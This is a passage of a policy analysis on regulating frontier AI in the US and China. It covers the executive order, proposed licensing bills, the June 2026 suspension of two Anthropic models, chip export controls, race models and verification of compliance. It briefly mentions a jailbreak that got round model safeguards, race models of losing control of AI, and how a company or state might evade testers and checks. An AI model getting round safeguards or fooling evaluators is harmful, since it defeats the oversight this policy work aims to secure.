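The order cites the president's general authority rather than any law on AI. A president can tell federal agencies how to work, but usually needs an act of Congress to put a new duty on private companies. By its own terms, the order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, taking part may still be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That pressure is real for a company with government customers, but a developer that depends little on the federal government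 could ignore it.

Money is another limit. CAISI, the federal centre that tests models under voluntary agreements, has a budget of $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way. That is a small fraction of what one frontier model can cost to build. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, which the conservative America First Policy Institute also supports.

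On 29 September, the administration added another voluntary arrangement, an accord signed by Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Companies can adopt useful practices under such an accord, but it gives the government no means of stopping a company that breaks its promises.

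### Proposals for a mandatory check

Sexton proposes that every company submit a frontier model to an independent evaluation before releasing it in the United States, and that any model that fails be kept off the market. Either CAISI or private auditors could do the evaluations. CAISI could use classified intelligence more easily, but it belongs to the executive branch, so a president could interfere with its decisions. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the companies they audit would pay them, which could lead them to approve models without real scrutiny.

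The FRONTIER Act, Representative Jay Obernolte's House bill, uses private auditors licensed by the government. An auditor who finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a launch whether to block the model. If Heron's auditor thought its safeguards were poor but the danger was not imminent, the launch could go ahead without any official's approval.

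Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded regulator on 14 July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

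Trust in this body would depend largely on its funding. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that pay their own evaluators to banks that paid for credit ratings of their own products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by having more public governors than industry ones, though public governors can acquire conflicts too. The council recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining "safe". It also warns that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

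Dario Amodei's proposal would regulate development as well as release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people.
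- The government would help to control the pace of frontier development, with power to block risky training.

The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would partly answer Helen Toner's objection about internal use. If Heron's developer finished a far more capable successor, it could not immediately use that successor to help build the following model. Amodei opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

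Anthropic has already adopted some of these measures voluntarily, including embedded evaluators. Outside the company, the plan was poorly received, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that it assumes careful management can make the risks of advanced AI acceptably small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", though he supports much of the proposed law.

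As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals, though a House committee voted on 25 June to advance a separate Obernolte bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that the process might be slow. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills still waiting in committee as members prepare for the new Congress in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

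### Who benefits from regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest companies shape regulation to their own advantage. Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that Anthropic can afford auditors and lawyers, and withstand a 90-day delay, more easily than a smaller rival can, so a law meant to reduce risk could also protect Anthropic from competition.

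Some people who want more regulation make a different version of the charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argued that even a sincere chief executive in that position should not decide how the industry is policed. If Sacks is right, Congress should be wary of passing the law, whereas Karpf's argument supports passing one and keeping companies from running it.

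Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has long argued for regulation, even when this led to accusations of capture, and has tried to put prudence ahead of profit. That is hard for an outsider to check, so the details of the proposals are better evidence. Anthropic's policy would exempt firms with small AI revenues and research budgets, which would protect most start-ups. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the federal rules. A company mainly seeking protection would more likely ask for the opposite on both points.

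These details only partly answer the charge. The exemptions would not help a mid-sized competitor just above the limits. And if government testers depended on the leading companies for expertise, those companies could shape the standards whatever the law required. Adequate public funding for CAISI would do more to limit that influence than assurances from any chief executive.

### The 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models

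The closest thing to a real test of unilateral US power over a model came in June 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the weeks before, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards.

According to Sexton, another company then found a "jailbreak", a way to get round some of those safeguards, and told administration officials who had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials set off the crackdown.

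The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, to whom the order did not apply.

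The directive's legal basis was export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. The department can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the directive could apply to foreign employees in California. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) identifies the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The department can send one without first writing a general rule or holding a public consultation.

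Mills calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 also covered some weights, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. The directive was therefore new in that the government enforced such controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes it as an escalation.

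Only ten days earlier, the executive order had disclaimed any intent to create a mandatory licence. There was no formal contradiction, because the disclaimer covers only one section of the order and another section leaves agencies' existing powers intact. But a developer that read the order as a promise of voluntary oversight would have been mistaken.

Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's understanding was that the jailbreak was essentially asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that recalling models for such narrow failures would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

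Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had information it did not share. But when the administration later lifted the restrictions, it did not explain its decision or say what had made the models safe to use again. Sexton asks whether the administration would have treated OpenAI the same way, given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The models were unavailable for 18 days, so they returned around 30 June.

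The episode shows that the government can cut off a hosted model's users worldwide within hours, without a new law. It could do so because Anthropic is an American company and still held the weights. The government could not have used a similar letter to recall weights that Heron's developer had already published. Export rules also generally exclude software that is already public.

It is much harder to say whether the suspension reduced any risk. The public evidence does not show that the jailbreak was dangerous, or that anything about the models changed in those 18 days. The government also intervened after a launch that its own testers had helped prepare. A licensing process would have forced officials to raise their concerns before hundreds of millions of people had access, and to apply the same standard to OpenAI.

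### Whether a licence would be constitutional

A mandatory licence would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publication. Opponents can argue that a model's weights and answers are forms of expression, so a licence would require Heron's developer to get the government's permission to speak.

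The closest precedent is a 1990s export-control case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code on the internet. A federal appeals panel decided in 1999 that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rule before a new decision, so the 1999 opinion is not binding precedent.

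Later rulings gave the government more freedom to regulate code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may have good reasons to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function rather than any ideas it expressed.

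Weights seem even more functional than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while weights are billions of numbers produced by training that mean little to a reader. A licence that depended on whether Heron can write working cyberattacks would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving in court, while one that depended on the political views in Heron's output would have almost none.

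The licensing procedure could matter as much as what is being licensed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, submit to prompt review by a judge and bear the burden of proof. If courts applied the same standard to AI, the government would have to show that Heron is dangerous. A licence that requires the developer to prove the model safe, as many safety advocates want, would then be at risk of being struck down. But courts might well decline to treat a model like a film, since regulators already make drug companies prove that medicines are safe.

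The First Amendment problem is probably worst for limits on releasing model weights, which is also where the safety argument is strongest. Putting Heron's weights online for anyone to study resembles publishing, but it is also the only form of release that nobody can reverse. Selling access to Heron is more like running a commercial service, which governments regulate all the time.

A licence would also be more likely to withstand a legal challenge if Congress created it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Courts often defer to the executive on national security, so a single letter like the one in June might survive, but a permanent licensing system built out of such letters would be more vulnerable. Anthropic wants the power to block unsafe releases to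 come from a statute and follow a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Control over chips

The Commerce Department's November rule addresses remote access to the chips developers need to train a model. US law already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to its office in another country. But a Chinese developer could rent time on the same chips in somebody else's data centre in, for example, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to close this kind of gap.

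Since 19 November, a supplier anywhere in the world has needed a US licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies if a data centre buys chips to serve other customers and later switches to Chinese customers. The rule still applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made machine.

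The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that combines the speed of the chips with the length of the numbers they process. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training used 40% of that capacity, 760 chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and take more than 30 years to match the 3 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Heron.

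The rule therefore makes it very difficult to train a model like Heron on rented chips without a licence. But in about a year, the same 760 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in Anthropic's proposal. A company could also rent just under the limit in several data centres. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as a unified whole, which should prevent a developer from splitting one large training run between them, provided officials can tell they are linked.

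US officials can press the owner of a Malaysian data centre to drop a customer by threatening to restrict its future chip purchases, but they cannot cut the customer off themselves. A US rule gives data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will divert them, with an exception for many US-owned companies. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants Congress to pass three further bills to tighten chip controls.

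How strict a licence requirement is depends on how readily officials grant licences. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began to decide case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The November rule is open to comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and how it adds up linked data centres.

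The same rule formally removed the Biden-era export category for model weights. The Commerce Department can probably still write another letter like the one Anthropic received, but no general category of controlled weights remains, even on paper.

Chip controls also don't depend on how careful a developer is. They make it harder for every Chinese company, including those that test their models thoroughly, to train a large model, but they don't restrict Heron's American developer. A Chinese company that already has enough chips, or can buy them at home, could train a model as capable as Heron and publish its weights without any US agency examining it first.

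## Why two countries acting together may cut more risk than one

Suppose a US agency refuses to license Heron, and six months later a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that is just as good at writing attacks on business software. The refusal gives software companies six valuable months to fix flaws in their products, but attackers still get the same ability in the end.

The argument for a bilateral measure is that a US-only policy leaves Chinese developers uncovered and may push them to take more risks, because they see a chance to overtake American developers who have slowed down. A rule that binds both countries would cover developers in both and remove each side's fear of falling behind, so both could be more careful.

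*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses that fear as a formula. In it, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. If the United States alone gives up 10 units of capability, its security falls by 10. If both countries give up 10 units and ψ is 0.8, US security falls by only 2 (10 − 0.8 × 10). The formula leaves out the risk of catastrophe, so it can explain why a government might refuse to slow down alone but can't show whether refusing would be right.

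Fear of losing ground to competitors can also stop a country from regulating AI at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite this danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when governments see AI as a race, they give up regulation at home and put off concrete limits abroad.

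### A model of a safety race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. They make these assumptions:

- Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
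- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. The reduction also makes disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, adding a risk of ε/n for n equally matched teams. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals this added risk, at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

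With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But neither will choose complete safety on its own, because the other could then win more often by choosing a lower safety level.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

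| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the modelled race, lower enmity between teams improves safety in every case. This supports the idea that a shared rule could help by making each country less afraid of the other's success. More information makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance does. That is a concern for an authorising body that would show each country how capable the other's AI models are, although the teams in the modelled race have no agreement to stop them acting on what they learn.

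Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions are enough to calculate what happens if a rule binds only one team, though they do not do so themselves. If two teams do not know their capabilities, μ and e both equal 1, and the rule requires one team to choose complete safety, the other does best with a safety level of about 0.82. That team then wins two-thirds of the time. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, or to zero if the rule binds both teams.

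The model therefore supports the claim about coverage, since binding both teams is safer than binding one. But it contradicts the claim that restraint by one side makes the other more reckless. The unbound team becomes more careful, because it no longer has to cut as many corners to win. The bound team's chance of winning falls from a half to a third, which a government might find unacceptable.

### Whether restraint by one side speeds up the other

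Whether a country that is behind would match another's restraint depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, with ruinous results for both states.

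In one possible outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the loser gets nothing, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. With the low technological uncertainty in one of the paper's scenarios, the leader does best to pause once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The laggard will not join the pause until losing control is about 3.6 times as bad. Between those figures, the leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but it still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because the state that paused wins most of the time.

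If the two states are instead equally capable, and losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". An agreement would be most useful here, since both governments prefer a joint pause and each only needs to believe that the other will keep to it. In Subversion, the laggard would need some other reason to sign, such as access to chips.

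In these models, developers make a single decision about the race, but in practice they can change speed as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and more likely the further ahead it gets. The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, they cannot both keep racing regardless, because the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

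In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leading firm that slows down earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, assuming its rival never slows down. If the rival instead slows down once it has caught up, both firms do better than in a race. So if a Chinese company sped up after the United States passed a licensing law, restraint could still succeed if the company slowed down after catching up. The model assumes firms that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

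They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, information makes things worse, but here it helps because a firm can respond to what it learns. A body that examined models during development could shorten the period of secrecy if both countries showed it their real models.

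*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, worth one step, and unsafe development, worth 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate payoff but increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had chosen it, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

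This suggests that American restraint might encourage Chinese restraint, especially if it reduced the gap between the countries. But the data did not support the main preregistered hypotheses, and the results about opponents and falling behind came from exploratory analysis. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both countries.

The claim that US restraint would make China more reckless is the weakest part of the argument for a bilateral measure. That could happen, particularly if Chinese leaders saw a brief chance to take the lead, but US restraint could also plausibly make China more cautious. The case for a bilateral measure does not depend on this claim, because a US-only policy would not cover Chinese developers either way.

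### An invented example of the risks

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that over the next 20 years American developers have a 6% chance of causing a disaster that kills at least a million people, and Chinese developers have a 4% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.94 × 0.96, or about 90.2%, so the total risk is about 9.8%.

Suppose also that a US-only measure would halve the American risk, while a bilateral measure would halve both the American and Chinese risks. The table shows the total risk under each measure, with separate totals for two ways Chinese developers might respond to a US-only measure.

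| Measure | American risk | Chinese risk | Total risk | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 4% | 9.8% | None |
| US-only, with no Chinese response | 3% | 4% | 6.9% | 2.9 |
| US-only, and Chinese developers hurry | 3% | 6% | 8.8% | 0.9 |
| US-only, and Chinese developers take more care | 3% | 3% | 5.9% | 3.9 |
| Bilateral | 3% | 2% | 4.9% | 4.8 |

The bilateral measure reduces risk the most in every case. A US-only measure still reduces total risk even when Chinese developers speed up, and would increase it only if the risk from Chinese developers rose from 4% to more than about 7%.

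Multiplying each measure's risk reduction by its chance of adoption can reverse the ranking. With no Chinese response, the US-only measure achieves about 60% of the bilateral reduction (2.9 ÷ 4.8), so the bilateral measure has the larger expected benefit only if its chance of adoption is more than about 60% of the US-only measure's. If the US-only measure has a 50% chance, the bilateral one needs more than 30%. That threshold falls to about 10% if US restraint would make Chinese developers hurry, and rises to about 40% if it would make them more careful.

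The 60% figure also depends on where the risk comes from. If American developers posed a 9% risk and Chinese developers 1%, a US-only measure would address most of the risk, and the bilateral measure would need to be about 90% as likely to be adopted as the US-only one. If the American risk were 4% and the Chinese risk 6%, it would need to be only about 39% as likely.

Adding the two countries' risks in this way makes sense if either country's AI models could cause a catastrophe on their own, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. In the race models, only the winner's AI matters, which fits a race to superintelligence better. The example would also be misleading if developers in both countries made the same dangerous mistake, because their risks would not then be independent.

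### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The share of the risk that comes from China depends partly on how capable its models are, and they are generally several months behind the best American ones. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and put it about eight months behind.

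Open-weight models seemed to be catching up with closed models in cyberattack skills earlier this year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to 10 months. The strongest open-weight model in the new tests was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI warns that the results do not show whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

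China looks much closer on some other measures. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A few per cent on a benchmark can still mean a large difference in capability, so these figures are of little use for judging danger.

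Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 far behind at cyberattacks. The most serious result an attacker can achieve is running their own code on the target. K3 never did this in 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

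K3 also fell from third to ninth in one intelligence ranking between July and mid-September, as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Since then, the United States has made it harder for Chinese developers to keep up. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. These defences and the new chip rule are delaying Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The gap could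 grow to nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026). The chip rule is only a few weeks old, so these effects are mostly forecasts.

On this evidence, a US refusal to release a model like Heron would delay the spread of its abilities by roughly four to nine months. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, but probably too short to prepare for a new biological threat. The same evidence weakens the case for urgency about China, because the most dangerous new abilities have so far appeared first in American companies, which are subject to US law.

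### The spread of open-weight models

Open-weight releases make Chinese models more important than their rankings suggest. In July, the market research firm Counterpoint Research found that only two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scored at least 50 on an intelligence index, a level the firm treats as frontier class. Both are Chinese. The closest model from outside China, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38.

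A slightly weaker model that anyone can download may be more dangerous than a stronger one behind an interface, because developers can't control how people use a model once they have downloaded it. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of 10 attempts, which suggests it could break into small, poorly defended networks once someone gave it initial access.

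Low prices also help these models spread. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was less capable, but an attacker can afford many more attempts with it.

A US licence would not cover any of these releases. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that a single jurisdiction is unlikely to contain open-weight models, because people can easily copy them across borders. Restrictions may also push users towards unsupervised providers. Gomes therefore favours making open models safer through international hardware controls over banning them.

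A bilateral measure would cover more of the supply than a US-only one. Gomes cites 2025 figures in which the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in large clusters of AI chips and China about 15%, for a combined share of roughly 90%. But developers elsewhere might eventually catch up, and a two-member body would need to add others as that happened.

### The case for acting alone

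The strongest practical reason to favour a US-only policy is speed. The United States has the most capable models and can regulate them without another country's consent, while negotiations with China could easily last longer than the American lead. A US law that covers the first company to build a dangerous model may therefore be more useful than a treaty that takes effect after several companies have built one.

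This is a good reason to start with a domestic measure, but the United States can still pursue talks. In the invented example, suppose the US-only measure has a 50% chance of adoption, the bilateral one has a 20% chance, and neither outcome affects the other. Pursuing only the US measure gives an expected benefit of 1.4 percentage points, while pursuing only the bilateral one gives about 1.0. Pursuing both, and falling back on the US measure if talks fail, gives 2.1.

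Chip controls also give the United States some power over Chinese developers, and Moonshot's forecast suggests that the effect could be large. Refusing to release an American model may also slow Chinese developers, because they cannot distil a model without access to it. So a US-only policy that includes chip controls may cover more of the Chinese risk than the simple argument about coverage implies. If such a policy cut the Chinese risk in the example from 4% to 3%, the total would be 5.9%, only one percentage point above the bilateral result.

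But slower developers are not necessarily safer, and a company with fewer chips may spend less on testing. If the experiment is any guide, falling further behind could also make developers take more risks. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds that distillation could undercut chip controls by letting Chinese companies build on American models' abilities. Chip controls delay Chinese companies, whereas a bilateral rule could require them to test their models and withhold dangerous ones.

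A bilateral body might also be weak, because two rival governments could trade votes or agree only on easy tests. In the example, a bilateral measure that cut each country's risk by a quarter would leave a total risk of 7.4%, worse than the 6.9% left by a US-only measure that halved the American risk. A bilateral measure would have to cut both risks by at least 30% to match the US-only one.

The two governments could avoid this problem by making the shared rule a minimum that each country could exceed. The United States would then lose nothing by joining a weak body, provided it kept its own licence. However, American companies would object to a stricter licence than the one their Chinese rivals faced, and Congress might weaken it to match.

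Finally, a US rule could make an agreement with China easier to reach. Chinese officials have little reason to accept limits on their companies that the United States does not impose on its own, and an American agency that already refused dangerous models would have tests and staff to offer a joint body. But China could benefit from American restraint without giving anything in return, as the laggard does in Subversion. Congress could reduce that problem by making part of the law conditional, for example by requiring a licence for every frontier model immediately but imposing longer delays on American developers only once China adopted an equivalent rule.

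## How each side could check the other's compliance

If the United States and China agreed on a release rule, Chinese officials would want to confirm that the version of Heron on sale was the one testers had examined, and American officials would want to confirm that no Chinese company had skipped the tests. Fairly modest methods could provide much of this assurance. A limit on training is much harder to verify, because each government would also need evidence that the other was not hiding a large training run.

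Existing rules in the European Union, the United States and China rely partly on what companies report about themselves. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks, and a rival government has even less reason to take a company's word.

### What each rule requires

If Heron's developer publishes the weights, it is easy to check that they are the ones that were tested. When testers examined the model, they would compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file. Anyone who downloaded the weights later could compute the hash again and compare the two, since changing even one number in the weights would change the hash.

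A hosted model is harder to check because customers never receive the file. The developer could pass the tests with one version and then sell access to another with weaker safeguards. Testers could ask the public version some of the original questions. But the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest company might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and treat them differently.

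An untested release is usually easy to notice, since a company that wants customers has to tell them about its product. If a Chinese company launched a rival to Heron without approval, US officials could test it the same day. Compliance with a compute threshold would be harder to check. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the company could say it had used 9 × 10²⁵, and officials might not be able to tell from the finished model whether that was true. The authorising body could avoid much of this dispute by also covering any model that scores above a set level on agreed tests. It would still struggle to detect a model that a company used only internally or supplied secretly to its government.

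A training limit has to cover models that nobody releases. Baker and colleagues divide the full task into four checks:

- Developers carried out their declared training and deployment as they described.
- The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
- Known data centres did no large-scale work that their owners failed to declare.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A country that wanted to cheat would look for the check most likely to miss it, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest check. A release rule depends mainly on the first two checks, for which the developer can provide evidence. The last two require evidence that something did not happen, and a government can't produce a document proving that it has no secret data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars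 to get round the checks.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and sales records | Who owns chips and roughly where they are | Smuggled or unregistered chips, and what any chip is doing | How much computing each company has | Sales records are; registries need some work |
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites | Few | Yes, for large sites |
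| Inspections | The equipment at a known or suspected site | Sites nobody suspects, and most past use | Building layouts and security | Yes |
| Devices that report chip use | Undeclared training on monitored chips | Chips without the devices | Potentially models and data, unless the analysis is confidential | No |
| Confidential tests | Whether a model passes agreed tests | Dangers the tests don't cover | Only the results, if the security holds | Pilots only |

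### Finding chips and data centres

A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to a data centre. This is practical for new chips because few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

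Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

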